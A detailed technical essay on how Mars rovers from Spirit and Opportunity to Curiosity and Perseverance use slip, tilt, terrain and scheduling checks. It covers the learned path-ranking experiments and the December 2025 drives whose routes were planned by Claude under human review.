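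The wheels kept turning for the remaining 50 m of the commanded drive, which takes about 22 minutes at normal speed. The churned tracks beside the rover were only 2 m long, and its wheels had dug in to the hubs, more than 10 cm deep.

The way each check worked suggests why it did not stop the drive.

| Check | What it compared with a limit | Likely reason it did not stop the rover |
|---|---|---|
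| Tilt | Angle of the body | The ripple was low, and the rover did not lean far |
| Suspension | Angles of the wheel supports | The wheels sank without a sudden drop into a hole |
| Motor current | Load on each motor | The wheels could still turn in the loose sand |
| Time limit | Time since the command began | The wheels finished their turns on schedule |
| Progress | Change in estimated position | The estimate came from wheel turns, which looked normal |
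| Terrain map | Shape of the ground ahead | The drivers had switched it off for the blind drive |

It is uncertain whether GESTALT would have rejected the ripple if it had been running. Its sides sloped about 15 degrees on average, within the usual tilt limit. Its full height exceeded the 20 cm step limit, but engineers had revised that test a year earlier so that the rover could cross gentle mounds. Biesiadecki and colleagues do not count the ripple as a geometric hazard. Any detour would have been due to the ripple's height, and GESTALT would still have accepted a flatter patch of equally soft sand.

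The rover finally stopped when the software detected that it had not turned properly at the end of the drive. Gyroscopes measured the rover's heading independently of its wheels, so the software could compare the commanded turn with the actual one. It had no independent measurement of distance during a blind drive.

The team already had a slip check that could have caught the problem. It stopped Spirit on sol 454, in mid-April 2005, about two weeks before Opportunity buried itself while driving without one. The drivers used the check on Spirit's sandy slopes, where they expected trouble, but not on Opportunity's plain. Past success on the ripples had persuaded them that the ground was safe, although the suspension and tilt readings from those crossings did not show how close the wheels had come to losing their grip.

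### Out of Purgatory

The team named the ripple Purgatory and spent more than a week testing escape methods in simulated Martian soil. It chose a method that used visual odometry with the usual logic reversed. The rover kept turning its wheels as long as the cameras showed little or no movement. It stopped if they showed substantial movement, or if the software could no longer match the images, so that it would not drive straight into more sand.

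Sand has few features for visual odometry to track, but Opportunity's wheel tracks had enough detail. From sol 463 to sol 483, slip stayed between 98.9% and 99.5%. On each of the first eight sols of driving, the rover moved no more than 7 cm. Maimone, Cheng and Matthies compared the onboard measurements with sharper images taken at the start and end of each sol, and found an average error of less than 2 mm per update. On sol 484, visual odometry failed three times in a row because Opportunity had broken free and moved too far for the software to match the features. The escape took 39 sols, or more than five weeks according to JPL's *Looking Back at 'Purgatory Dune'* (2005).

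Opportunity then stayed nearby to examine the ripple. *Opportunity Mars Rover mission* (Arvidson, Ashley and colleagues, 2011) dates its departure to sol 511 and the first drives under a new routine to sols 520 to 524. The rover drove blind, initially for at most 5 m, then took a 20 cm step with visual odometry to measure its slip. If it had made too little progress, the drive ended. The drivers also steered around large ripples, which the team nicknamed "purgatoids".

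Checking at intervals was a compromise between speed and safety. Driving 5 m blind takes about two and a half minutes and a check takes about three more, so the rover could cover nearly 60 m an hour, about half its blind speed but several times faster than driving with visual odometry at every step. But the rover could spin its wheels for up to 5 m before the next check.

The checks soon stopped several drives. In June 2005, while still working near Purgatory, Opportunity advanced only 17.1 cm on a commanded 25 cm arc. Mars Daily reports that this 32% slip exceeded the 30% limit, so the rover skipped the next arc. On sol 603, the rover measured 44.5% slip, above a limit of 40%, after driving the first 5 m of a planned 45 m, according to *Opportunity Backs Out Of Potentially Sticky Situation* (2005). Two sols later it backed out onto rock. SpaceRef's *NASA Mars Rover Opportunity’s Time in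 Purgatory* (2006) describes another successful stop at a ripple called Telluride.

Some of these stops may have been unnecessary, since the rover might have got through the sand. But if each stop took two sols, 19 needless stops would have lost the team no more time than one repeat of Purgatory. The same 40% limit that stopped Spirit too often was reasonable for Opportunity, because high slip was rare on its level plain.

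### Causes, effects and what a sensor can measure

Purgatory suggests that a safety envelope protects only against hazards that appear in the variables it measures. Opportunity stayed inside every limit on tilt, suspension, current and time while its wheels dug a hole. Tightening those limits would probably have caused more false alarms without detecting the sand.

A check can catch a hazard it does not measure directly if it measures one of the hazard's effects and that effect appears while the rover can still recover. Spirit had no sensor that could detect a rock inside a wheel, but on sol 339 such a rock stalled the wheel's motor. Opportunity's suspension limits could stop the rover at a hole that no camera had found.

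The measurement must also not depend on an assumption that the hazard makes false. On sol 446 the software tracked the rover's position, but it calculated that position by assuming that turning wheels move the rover. A progress check based on that calculation could not detect slip, the condition it was most needed for. Visual odometry made the same kind of check useful because it measured movement against the ground.

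A slip limit responds to lack of progress, whether the cause is sand, a buried slab or a failing wheel. Like the tilt limit, it works regardless of who or what chose the path, and it does not require predicting how the ground will behave. The drivers could so apply it in places like Larry's Lookout, where neither they nor the software could detect the danger in advance.

### Where the slip check fell short

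The check still depended on what the cameras could see. On bare sand, drivers often had to point the cameras at the rover's tracks, sometimes driving backwards to get a clear view. On sol 235, the software tracked Opportunity's own shadow, which offered more features than the ground around it. Because a shadow travels with the rover, the software underestimated how far the rover had moved. This mistake would tend to cause a needless stop. On sols 137 and 141, a badly chosen setting let the features cluster in one small area, which produced several wrong positions. Later software let drivers reject position updates that were implausibly large or pointed in an unlikely direction.

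A longer interval between checks saves time but lets the wheels dig deeper. Opportunity bogged down again in mid-2006, and *Mars rover opportunity hits rough sand* (2006) reports almost 24 m of wheel spin with very little progress. This is far more than a single 5 m segment, so the drivers may have spaced the checks more widely by then, or the total may include more than one attempt to drive. The wheels spun less than half as far as they had at Purgatory, and the rover was in less serious trouble.

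Engineers later added a check that detected signs of digging at three or more wheels at once, without needing images. Mars Daily reports that it stopped a planned 13 m drive after 85 cm in November 2016. Slip remained a routine reason for stopping even after more than ten years on Mars. Rayl (2014) describes a drive in October 2014 that ended after 1.5 m because of high slip.

The most serious limitation of a slip check is that it can stop a rover from digging deeper but cannot free it. In spring 2009, Spirit was driving beside a low plateau called Home Plate when its wheels broke through a thin crust into soft sand, at a place the team named Troy. The crust had hidden the sand from the cameras, and high slip could show up only after the wheels had broken through. Spirit was also in worse condition than Opportunity had been at Purgatory. It was driving backwards and dragging a right front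 wheel that no longer worked (Wagstaff 2008, *Smart Robots on Mars*, a lecture revised for print in 2009).

The team spent months rehearsing Spirit's escape in a sandbox at JPL and began driving in November 2009. The right rear wheel then failed as well, which left the rover with four working wheels. It made some progress, but winter was approaching, and in January 2010 NASA announced that the rover would work as a stationary science station.

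The northward-tilt check could only stop a drive, so it could not help Spirit, which had to move to tilt its panels towards the winter Sun. Spirit stopped communicating in March 2010, and NASA ended its attempts to reach the rover in May 2011.

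## Curiosity and Perseverance: more autonomy under the same kind of check

Curiosity landed in August 2012, and its team made slip checks a normal part of driving. The rover used some form of visual odometry for over 88% of its driving in the first seven years. One cycle took about 47 seconds, compared with nearly three minutes on Spirit and Opportunity, and the rover usually ran one every metre. By default, it stopped if slip exceeded 60% once or 40% twice in a row. *Mars Curiosity Rover Mobility Trends During the First Seven Years*, by Rankin, Maimone and colleagues, traces this reliance on visual odometry to Opportunity's five weeks stuck in sand. The paper also accounts for every drive up to August 2019, so it is the best count of how often fixed limits stop a rover.

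### What stopped Curiosity

Curiosity attempted 738 drives in those seven years, completing 622 and covering 21.3 km. System checks unrelated to mobility ended 53 drives early or kept them from starting. Mobility checks did the same to the other 63, which is about one drive in twelve, or one for every 340 m travelled.

The most common cause overall was the time of day by which driving had to end. Rankin and colleagues call a stop "expected" if the drivers had predicted it in that day's plan, and this limit produced 26 of the 29 expected stops. Drivers often let AutoNav run until its time was up, so such a stop was no sign of trouble. They had predicted only three of the 63 mobility stops, which had the following causes:

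| Cause | Drives |
|---|---|
| Suspension angle out of range | 13 |
| Too much slip | 11 |
| No safe path in the terrain map | 7 |
| Stalled wheel or steering motor | 7 |
| Visual odometry failures | 5 |
| Heading out of range | 4 |
| Command ran too long | 4 |
| Too much tilt | 3 |
| Too much forward pitch | 2 |
| Edge of a permitted corridor | 2 |
| Earlier drive in the same plan had failed | 2 |
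| Obstacle too close, too little progress, or high motor current (one each) | 3 |

About two-thirds of these stops came from measurements of the rover's own angles, motors or slip. The terrain map, which GESTALT still produced on Curiosity, accounted for only eight. That number is a poor guide to the map's usefulness, because the rover used the map only in guarded and AutoNav driving, and a count of stops doesn't include successful detours around rocks.

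### Limits set just above the prediction

Rover drivers chose the limits for each drive or part of a drive. They simulated the drive on a three-dimensional model of the terrain, found the largest tilt and suspension angles in the simulation, and typically set the limits slightly higher. Opportunity's drivers had used tilt limits this way inside Endurance Crater, and the method became routine on Curiosity. On sol 472, for example, the simulation predicted a tilt of at most 8 degrees, so the drivers set the limit at 12 instead of the default 30. The rover stopped at 12.3 degrees.

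These figures do not show how many stops were needless, because an unexpected stop can still be justified. Some were needless and others were not. Curiosity's stop at 64.8% slip on sol 2086 was justified. The drivers raised the limit to 90% for the next drive, in which slip reached 98.7% and the rover made no forward progress. Two sols later, the rover backed up one metre and took another route.

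The stop on sol 1689 was needless because the team had set a heading limit incorrectly. On sol 683, AutoNav turned the rover to avoid an obstacle and, having no information about the heading limits, exceeded one that the drivers had set to detect slip. AutoNav and the heading check both worked as designed, but together they ended the drive needlessly. A learned planner could cause many stops of this kind if it has no access to the limits around it.

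Curiosity's team could tolerate such stops. It cleared 81% of the mobility faults within a sol or two, and the rover covered 91.7% of the distance it attempted. Even if all 63 mobility stops had been unnecessary and each had lasted two sols, the team would have lost 126 of 2,488 sols, or about 5%.

### More than 1,000 monitors and 39 responses

A separate program called the fault-protection engine coordinates Curiosity's reactions to failures across the whole vehicle. Benowitz (2014), in *The Curiosity Mars Rover's Fault Protection Engine*, counts more than 1,000 monitors, which check for signs of trouble, and 39 responses, which are sets of actions for dealing with it. With at least 25 monitors per response on average, many different faults probably lead to the same recovery.

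Rankin and colleagues report that safe mode kept Curiosity from attempting three planned drives, which are not among the 738. In one case, the software found an inconsistency on sol 1389 and restarted the computer in safe mode, so the rover missed its drive on sol 1391.

People could also switch off a response they judged to be a nuisance. Five times, an electrical short in the nuclear generator kept Curiosity from starting a drive. On sol 1309, the team set the software to ignore such shorts when using the drive and steering motors, and the shorts never blocked a drive again.

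### Holes in the wheels

Around sol 490, the team found damage to the thin aluminium skin of Curiosity's wheels. Jennifer Trosper, an engineer at JPL, told The Robot Report that small, pointed rocks had made holes in the wheels and that "our AutoNav didn't avoid those". A sharp stone a few centimetres high could pass all of GESTALT's tests, much as soft sand did.

The sand at Purgatory caused slip, which a camera could measure during the drive. Curiosity's wheel damage built up over many drives, and none of the checks that stopped the rover in its first seven years measured the condition of its wheels. The rover could stay within all its limits every sol and still wear them out. A limit on a vehicle's current state gives little protection against cumulative damage unless someone also tracks the total.

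The team tried several remedies. Tests on Earth showed that driving backwards reduced the forces on the wheels, so from sol 546 Curiosity drove mostly backwards. But the rover then had to turn around to start a drive and again to photograph the ground ahead. Two half-turns added up to 10 m of travel for a front wheel. The damage rate did not change, and the team largely gave up driving backwards on sol 671.

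From sol 1678, new software adjusted the speed of each wheel eight times a second. A wheel climbing over a rock has farther to go than one on flat ground, so the software turned it faster. This preserved the wheels but slowed driving somewhat. The scientists and drivers also looked for gentler ground and marked bad patches by hand, at first with help from a learned terrain classifier that ran on Earth.

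Worries about the wheels also made the drivers more cautious about AutoNav. They sometimes crossed small hidden areas with guarded driving instead, so that the rover could not choose a new route over sharp rocks. When they did use AutoNav, strict settings could end a drive early. On sol 677, the terrain map marked a low ridge as impassable, and AutoNav steered sharply left to avoid it. After half a metre, the rover was too close to the ridge for the software to let it continue, and the drive ended 36.8 m short of its goal.

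Perseverance landed in February 2021 with nearly the same chassis as Curiosity but sturdier wheels, which have 48 gently curved treads instead of 24 chevrons. Engineers strengthened the wheels so that the terrain check could keep ignoring small sharp rocks.

### Choosing the next path while still driving

Perseverance's reference mission called for 12 km of driving in 85 sols, an average of 141 m per driving sol. Curiosity's median was about 28 m, partly because its checks took time. *Mars 2020 Autonomous Rover Navigation* (McHenry, Abcouwer and colleagues, 2020) gives Curiosity's average speed as 103 m an hour without camera-based checks, 46 m with visual odometry, 15.7 m with hazard avoidance and 11.3 m with both.

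The old terrain test was also too cautious for Jezero Crater, where Perseverance landed and where rocks cover up to 15 or 20% of the ground in places. McHenry and colleagues found that treating the rover as a disc hindered it once rocks covered more than 7% of the ground. At 15%, the chance of finding a 100 m path was close to zero.

Perseverance therefore has a second computer for image processing, with a chip that engineers can configure for a specific task. The main computer still builds the hazard map, chooses the path and controls the motors. It can also process the images if the second computer fails, but the rover then drives much more slowly. Perseverance measures about 600,000 points each time it images the terrain, compared with about 15,000 for Spirit.

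Perseverance's two computers let it plan while it drives. The rover moves in steps of about a metre, each lasting at least 24 seconds, and takes a pair of images at the start of each step. While the wheels turn, the second computer processes these images and the main computer chooses the next step. Without this overlap, Perseverance would drive less than half as fast.

Planning ahead creates a risk that Spirit and Opportunity did not face, because they stood still while GESTALT worked. Perseverance chooses a path from where it expects to be at the end of the current step, but slip can take it somewhere else. The newest part of its map also comes from images taken at the start of the previous step. The software therefore checks the chosen motion again just before the rover executes it, using a more recent position estimate.

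The navigation program, ENav, keeps a map of ground heights and ranks candidate paths by estimated cost. It then runs a separate safety test, Approximate Clearance Evaluation (ACE), starting with the top-ranked path. According to *Machine Learning Based Path Planning for Improved Rover Navigation*, ENav continues down the list until it finds a path that passes. The ranking determines which paths ACE tests first but cannot make an unsafe path pass. If the ranking is poor, ENav spends more time on these computationally heavy tests, and the rover may have to wait.

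This design separates proposing a path from checking it more clearly than GESTALT did, but both steps use the same height map. If the map is missing a rock, ENav may rank a path over that rock highly and ACE may approve it.

Engineers started work on ENav before most of the rover's new flight software existed. *A ROS-based Simulator for Testing the Enhanced Autonomous Navigation* explains that they needed a separate simulator to try the algorithms early and move to more realistic tests later.

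### How ACE finds the worst case

The ideal test would calculate exactly how the rover would settle on the ground at each point along a path. Drivers on Earth do this in their simulations. The calculation has to find where six wheels on a jointed suspension touch uneven ground, usually by repeated trial and correction, and it is too slow for the onboard computer. ACE instead calculates how bad the rover's position could be. Otsu, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *Fast Approximate Clearance Evaluation for Rovers with Articulated Suspension Systems*, describe four steps:

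1. For a given position and heading, draw a rectangle around every place where each wheel could touch the ground.
2. Find the lowest and highest ground in each rectangle.
3. Calculate the most extreme tilt, suspension angles and body height that these wheel heights allow.
4. Reject the position if any of the worst cases breaks a limit.

A simplified pair of wheels shows how the method works. Suppose that one rigid beam connects a front and a rear wheel 100 cm apart. The height map gives ground between 0 and 15 cm in the front wheel's rectangle, and between −5 and 5 cm in the rear wheel's. The angle of the beam is

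angle = sin⁻¹((front height − rear height) / 100)

The beam points up most steeply if the front wheel stands on its highest ground and the rear wheel on its lowest. The height difference is then 15 − (−5) = 20 cm, and the angle is 11.5 degrees. In the opposite case, the front wheel is at 0 cm and the rear at 5 cm, and the beam points down by 2.9 degrees. The angle must lie between these two values whatever ground the wheels touch, so the position passes if the limit is 15 degrees.

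The same ranges give the ground clearance. The midpoint of the beam can be no lower than (0 − 5) / 2 = −2.5 cm. If the rover's underside is 50 cm above the beam and a 30 cm rock lies halfway between the wheels, the clearance there is at least 50 − 2.5 − 30 = 17.5 cm, so the rover can straddle the rock. The older disc test, with its 20 cm step limit, would reject the position because the rock is somewhere under the vehicle.

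ACE can still reject safe ground. If a stone at the edge of the front rectangle rises to 25 cm, the worst angle becomes 17.5 degrees and the position fails, even if the wheel would miss the stone. Otsu and colleagues accept such errors as long as ACE does not approve an unsafe path.

The real rover has three wheels on each side, which gives eight combinations of lowest and highest wheel positions. Testing these extremes is enough because each relevant angle changes in only one direction as a wheel rises. The calculation takes a fixed number of steps, with no trial and error.

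### What the bound guarantees

ACE is deliberately less strict than the disc test, but it supports a stronger claim. GESTALT scored the ground, and a safe score relied on a generous margin around the vehicle. ACE calculates bounds on the rover's tilt, suspension angles and clearance for a particular heading. The reactive checks measure the actual tilt and suspension angles during the drive. If ACE had calculated a maximum angle of 11.5 degrees for a wheel pair and the angle reached 14, engineers would know that one of ACE's assumptions had failed, even though the rover was still within its safety limit.

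ACE's check relies on several assumptions. The true height of the ground under each wheel must lie within the range taken from the map, so that range has to allow for stereo measurement errors. The wheels must also be inside their rectangles, which depends on the rover following its path. ACE tests positions at intervals, typically tens of centimetres apart, so the intervals must be short enough not to miss a hazard.

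ACE's guarantee also depends on the ground keeping its shape under the wheels. On sol 711, Curiosity's wheels had sunk about 9 cm into sand. If the rear wheel in the example sank that far, its lowest height would be −14 cm instead of −5 cm, and the worst angle would be 16.9 degrees. That exceeds both the supposedly guaranteed maximum of 11.5 degrees and the 15-degree limit. Otsu and colleagues note that the height ranges may have to allow for sinking, slip and soft ground, depending on the terrain. ACE cannot determine the size of that allowance from the shape of the surface.

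### More than 45 km

Perseverance passed Opportunity's distance record on 11 October 2026, its 2,006th sol, when its total reached 45.22 km. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026) reports that AutoNav evaluated the terrain for more than 90% of that distance, compared with about 5% for Spirit and Opportunity. The 5% presumably covers their whole missions, since AutoNav's share was 21 to 27% in their first 19 months.

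Evaluating the terrain does not always mean choosing the path. Maimone, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Roving on the Edge*, divide the distance up to December 2025 by driving mode:

| Who chose the path | Could the terrain map stop the rover? | Distance | Share | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onboard program | Yes | 31,857 m | 75.3% | 93 m/h |
| Rover drivers (guarded) | Yes | 257 m | 0.6% | 91 m/h |
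| Rover drivers (unguarded) | No | 9,911 m | 23.4% | 82 m/h |

In unguarded driving, the rover followed the path sent from Earth regardless of any terrain map it was building. The 90% figure probably includes some of this distance, so the best estimate of the share driven under a predictive check is about 76%.

AutoNav had cut Curiosity's speed by about 85%, but Perseverance drove slightly faster with it than without it. Perseverance's drivers may have kept the harder ground for themselves, so the comparison does not show that AutoNav speeds up driving. But they no longer had to switch off the terrain check to cover a useful distance. On Perseverance's longest drive, 411.7 m on sol 1540, AutoNav chose the path for 403 m.

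Perseverance also drove a record 699.9 m without human review, according to a paper led by Vandi Verma and cited in JPL's *Autonomous Systems Help NASA’s Perseverance Do More Science on Mars*. That drive was on the fairly flat floor of Jezero Crater. The rover later navigated a boulder field at Snowdrift Peak, the kind of terrain engineers had designed ENav and ACE to handle.

Sand remained a problem. In autumn 2024, Perseverance began climbing out of the crater on Summerland Trail, a slope of 15 to 20 degrees. The team expected an easy drive because the ground looked like soil that both rovers had crossed before. But the wheels got very little grip, and many drives ended in slip faults even after the drivers raised the limits. They eventually found a way up along the northern side, where rocks showed through the soil. At another site, slip exceeded 94% and the scientists gave up their target.

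People still adjusted the limits when the terrain changed. Near the top of the climb, the ground had so few visible features that visual odometry failed repeatedly, and the failures ended two drives. For the next drive, the drivers disabled the limit on failures and required a successful slip measurement only every 20 m. They thought this was safe because the ground had been firm and because, according to its design specification, the rover could free itself after 20 m of wheel travel without progress.

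Longer drives also need a more reliable position estimate, because small errors add up. In February 2026, Perseverance matched its own images to a map made from orbit and corrected its position without help from Earth. The calculation ran on a commercial processor that radiation could disturb, and engineers had found at least 46 unreliable bits in its memory. The rover therefore accepted a position only if two runs agreed, normally to within 10 cm. The first run failed and the next two matched. Requiring agreement protects against random memory errors, but two runs could agree on a wrong position if the matching method were at fault.

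### A schedule that changes during the day

Perseverance also schedules much of its own work. Until October 2023, people on Earth fixed the time of each activity in advance and left a margin in case it took longer than expected. *In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines, 2024) reports that activities on Curiosity took 28% less time than planned on average. At that rate, an activity with a 60-minute slot would finish after about 43 minutes, and the rover could sit idle for the other 17.

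The new scheduler, the On Board Planner, took over on 5 October 2023. The rover now decides when and in what order to do activities, when to heat equipment and when to sleep, which people on Earth used to decide (Hazelrig, 2025, *Simple Planner*). People still choose which activities to request. The scheduler makes a new plan when the rover wakes, or when an activity finishes early or late, fails, or is vetoed by another check. It adds activities one at a time and does not undo earlier choices, which reduces computation but can miss a better schedule (JPL, 2025).

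*Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2026) reports that by December 2025 the scheduling system had run for more than 700 sols and revised the schedule an average of 16 times a day. Chien calls it a "search-based AI system". It searches for a schedule that fits the current conditions, rather than using a learned policy, which might choose a path based on training data. JPL introduced it in stages so that the operations team could get used to it.

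Chien, Francis and Gaines (2026), in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*, report much less idle time. Scientific productivity rose by more than 10%, according to Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026). That gain is smaller than Curiosity's 28% might suggest, perhaps because the rover can use spare time only if it also has the energy and data capacity for another activity.

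The scheduler works within limits on those resources. *The Mars 2020 OnBoard Planner* (Gaines, 2025) lists a minimum and a maximum battery charge, a charge that must remain when the next plan takes over, and a limit on data volume. Operators choose the values. The handover charge prevents a busy afternoon from using energy that the next day's plan needs, which a minimum alone would not do.

A limit on battery charge is easier to apply than a limit on terrain, because the rover can measure its charge directly and usually has hours to respond. But the scheduler uses these limits while building its own plan, so a software error could affect both the plan and its compliance with the limits. The scheduler also controls when the rover sleeps, and if it failed to put the computer to sleep, the rover would need a separate limit on waking time, like the one engineers added to Curiosity after sol 200.

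## Learned planners tried under Perseverance's checks

Because ENav ranks candidate paths and ACE makes the final safety decision, engineers can change the ranking without changing the safety test. Before Perseverance landed, JPL tried this in simulation, using a neural network for part of the ranking. In December 2025, it used a generative AI model at a higher level of planning, to set the waypoints for two real drives. In both cases, a learned component proposed where to go, and a separate check determined whether the rover could go there.

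### Predicting which paths will pass

*Machine Learning Based Path Planning for Improved Rover Navigation*, by Neil Abcouwer and colleagues at JPL, addresses a shortage of computing time. In the configuration they tested, ENav builds each candidate path from one of 14 initial turns (including no turn) followed by two 3 m arcs, each chosen from 11 options. This gives 14 × 11 × 11 = 1,694 paths, each reaching about 6 m ahead. The rover drives only the first metre of the chosen path before it plans again.

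ACE tests a position every 25 cm, or 12 times per arc. Many paths share their first arc, so testing all of them takes

(14 × 11 + 14 × 11 × 11) × 12 = 22,176 checks

Each check takes 10 to 20 milliseconds on the rover's processor, so the full set would take well over three minutes. ENav avoids this by testing the most promising paths first. The original ranking is based on driving time, the tilt and roughness of the ground, and the estimated cost of the remaining route. It does not account for where each wheel would stand, so on rocky ground ACE can reject most of the top-ranked paths. The developers call it "overthinking" when a planning cycle needs more than 275 checks, or about 3 to 4 seconds, because the rover may then have to stop.

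The network takes ENav's map of ground heights and predicts the probability that ACE would reject the rover at each point. It produces eight maps of these probabilities, one for each heading at 45-degree intervals. For a heading in between, the software combines the maps for the two nearest headings. It then adds the predicted probabilities along each path to the path's cost, sorts the list again and passes it to ACE.

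The training data came entirely from simulation. The team ran ENav on 1,500 artificial terrains, saved eight height maps from each and applied ACE to every point on them at all eight headings. They used 9,500 of the resulting 12,000 examples for training and the other 2,500 for validation. The network agreed with ACE about 95% of the time on the validation maps.

That is accurate enough to sort a list but not to approve a path. A 6 m path has 24 test positions, so if the network's errors were independent, about two paths in three would contain at least one wrong prediction. Real errors probably cluster around the edges of rocks, which would lower that share, but mistakes there also matter most.

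ACE labeled the examples so people didn't have to, but this meant the network could learn only what ACE measures. ACE has no test for soft ground, so nothing in the training labels marked sand as dangerous.

### Results on simulated terrain

Abcouwer and colleagues then tested the network on a separate set of terrains, with a goal 80 m from the start. They called a terrain benign if it sloped no more than 15 degrees and rocks covered no more than 7% of it, and complex if it was steeper or rockier. On benign terrain, the original ranking and the learned one both reached the goal in more than 99% of trials. *MLNav*, the follow-up paper of 2022, gives these results for complex terrain:

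| Version of ENav | Reached the goal | Extra distance over a straight line | Checks per planning cycle | Cycles with overthinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ranking | 69.9% | 25.4% | 377 | 20% |
| Learned ranking | 72.5% | 20.4% | 283 | 7.1% |
| Original ranking, stops at first safe path | 69.0% | 22.1% | 216 | 19% |
| Learned ranking, stops at first safe path | 69.3% | 19.5% | 90 | 6.5% |
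| As above, with 4,050 paths | 73.9% | 17.6% | 142 | 10.3% |
| As above, with arcs of 1, 2 and 3 m | 78.8% | 17.6% | 317 | 12.6% |

The network accounts for only part of the fall from 377 checks to 90. ENav normally keeps testing until it has made 275 checks, even if it has already found a safe path, because a later check may find one with more room to spare. Switching off this rule while keeping the original ranking cut the number to 216. The network then cut it to 90.

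At 12 milliseconds per check, this second reduction saves about a second and a half per planning cycle. The network's running time must be subtracted from that saving, but Abcouwer and colleagues had not measured it. *MLNav* reports a running time of 125 milliseconds, measured on an Nvidia computer that stood in for future space hardware and is far faster than Perseverance's processor.

The learned ranking alone did not clearly increase the share of successful trials, since the rise from 69.9% to 72.5% is within the margin of error. The rovers did take shorter routes, which Abcouwer and colleagues explain by how the network handles narrow gaps between rocks. ACE can approve a gap that is no longer safe once the rover slips slightly to one side, and the rover then has to back out or turn sharply. The network's predictions vary more smoothly across the map and tend to steer the rover away from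 such gaps, so the learned ranking may have added some margin to the fixed check.

The team also got this benefit without learning, by writing a simple formula that penalised steep ground anywhere the wheels might stand. The formula shortened the routes as much as the network did and cut overthinking to 14.2%, although slightly fewer trials succeeded.

The planner succeeded most often when it used the saved time to consider a more varied set of paths. When it looked farther ahead instead, with 9 m paths, only 59.9% of trials succeeded, perhaps because stereo and slip errors are too large at that distance.

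*MLNav* reports as its most significant result that no trial failed because the rover broke a safety limit. This is good evidence that the engineers had connected the network without creating a way to bypass ACE. It is weaker evidence about ACE itself, because ACE was the same program with either ranking and had to approve every path the simulated rover drove.

### Two Martian drives replayed

The *MLNav* team also reconstructed the terrain from two of Perseverance's early drives. On sol 122 the rover had driven about 30 m to a goal that engineers had placed behind a rock as a final test of AutoNav. On sol 178 it had driven about 85 m, partly along a rocky ridge, and the team could reconstruct the last 15 m. They had few drives to choose from because the rover does not usually send back all the images it takes on the way.

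In simulation, the average number of checks fell from 284 to 42.7 on the sol 122 terrain and from 271 to 28.3 on the sol 178 terrain. The routes were much the same, which is encouraging because the network was trained only on artificial terrain made before the landing. But the learned version stopped at the first safe path, while the original apparently kept its usual minimum of 275 checks, so the original's averages could hardly have been much lower. Both terrains also counted as benign, and ordinary ENav had already crossed them on Mars.

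### What JPL changed instead

*MLNav* named a trial on a test rover on Earth as the next step. No published source indicates that the network has since run on Mars. In September 2026, *Learning to Drive on Mars*, written partly at JPL, still described planetary rovers' terrain assessment as largely geometric.

ENav ran into the kind of trouble the network was meant to relieve. From March to May 2024, Perseverance could not use AutoNav at all because the ground was too steep, too rocky or both. Maimone and colleagues explain that ENav had not allowed tilts above 16 degrees since landing. Engineers had based this limit on the worst performance of a test rover in pure sand dunes.

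Engineers revised the command sequences, raised limits such as the maximum tilt after running simulations, and changed parts of the software. The rover began using the new version, with 12 changes to ENav, in August 2025. A better ranking of paths could have helped among dense rocks if a safe path existed far down the list, but not on a 17-degree slope, because reordering the list doesn't make a forbidden path pass the checks.

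Even these conventional changes were slow to reach the rover. Engineers had removed some wheel motors from Perseverance's copy on Earth for endurance tests, so they could not finish the driving tests in time. The project uploaded the software anyway and kept untested new features switched off. A neural network would presumably need the same tests, and it would also need an onboard computer fast enough to run it.

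### The AI-planned drives of December 2025

For Perseverance's drives of 8 and 10 December 2025, JPL used Anthropic's model Claude to plan the route, a job rover drivers normally do. Claude worked mainly from terrain slope maps and images from HiRISE, a high-resolution camera on an orbiter. It identified bedrock, boulder fields, sand ripples and other features, then laid out a continuous route with waypoints, according to NASA JPL.

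In Anthropic's account, JPL engineers first gave Claude data and experience from years of driving the rover. Claude then built the route from ten-metre segments, criticised its own draft and revised the waypoints. It wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, a format that dates from the Spirit and Opportunity mission.

The engineers ran the commands through the rover's "digital twin", a virtual copy that drivers use every day. They checked more than 500,000 variables, including the rover's projected positions, to confirm that the commands were compatible with the flight software and to predict hazards along the route. Perseverance then drove 210 m on 8 December and 246 m two days later.

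NASA JPL's release says that the AI created the route "without the input of human route planners", using the same imagery and data they use. Other accounts qualify both points. NASA's *Mapping Perseverance's Route With AI* shows that rover drivers planned the start of the second drive themselves, from pictures the rover had taken of the ground ahead. Anthropic reports that Claude had not seen the ground-level images, which showed the sand ripples on either side of one narrow corridor more clearly than the view from orbit. The drivers therefore divided the route more finely there, which Anthropic describes as an example of the minor changes the plans needed.

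AutoNav remained active between the waypoints. JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance's AI-Planned Drive on Mars*, an animation of the second drive made from the rover's data, shows the height map the rover built on the way and the alternative paths it evaluated at each moment. AutoNav could choose only paths inside "keep-in zones", areas marked on the map beforehand. The rover covered the 246 m in two and a half hours, or about 98 m an hour, which is close to its average speed with AutoNav.

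The public accounts do not list the limits on tilt, slip and motor current for these drives. These limits were presumably active as usual, and Perseverance measures its slip on over 99% of its driving.

### How much two drives can prove

The drives showed that a general-purpose model could turn orbital images into a usable route and valid commands, and that JPL could fit such a model into its existing process without new software on the rover. Perseverance receives each waypoint as a set of coordinates and handles it the same way whether a person or a model chose it.

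Two safe drives are very little evidence of how often the model makes a serious mistake. A planner that produced a bad route one time in four would still have a 56% chance of producing two good ones in a row. The drives also tested more than the model, because its route passed through human review and a simulation, and AutoNav then chose the actual path around the rocks. A safe arrival could mean that the original route was good or that one of these later steps corrected it.

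A fairer test of the model would compare its routes with those of experienced drivers over the same ground and count the corrections each needed before approval. Neither JPL nor Anthropic has reported such a comparison for these drives. Anthropic does report the engineers' estimate that the method will halve route-planning time. Planning routes with the model does not seem to have become routine since. In October 2026, JPL still described AutoNav as plotting a course between waypoints that rover planners on Earth select.

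### Wasted time and exposure to danger

The ranking network runs between the height map and ACE in the rover's planning cycle. If its predictions are wrong, ENav tests bad paths first. In the worst case, ENav would run all 22,176 checks, taking about four and a half minutes at 12 milliseconds each, and a drive full of such delays would run out of time. For the hazards that ACE covers, a bad ranking therefore wastes driving time but does not endanger the rover.

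The order of the list matters more for other hazards. Suppose one path crosses firm, bumpy bedrock, another crosses smooth sand, and both pass ACE. If ENav stops at the first path that passes, the ranking alone determines which one the rover takes. A network trained on ACE's results is not trained to avoid the sand and may well rank that path higher. The original ranking has a similar bias because it penalises roughness. The weakness therefore predates the network, and keeping ACE unchanged does not remove it.

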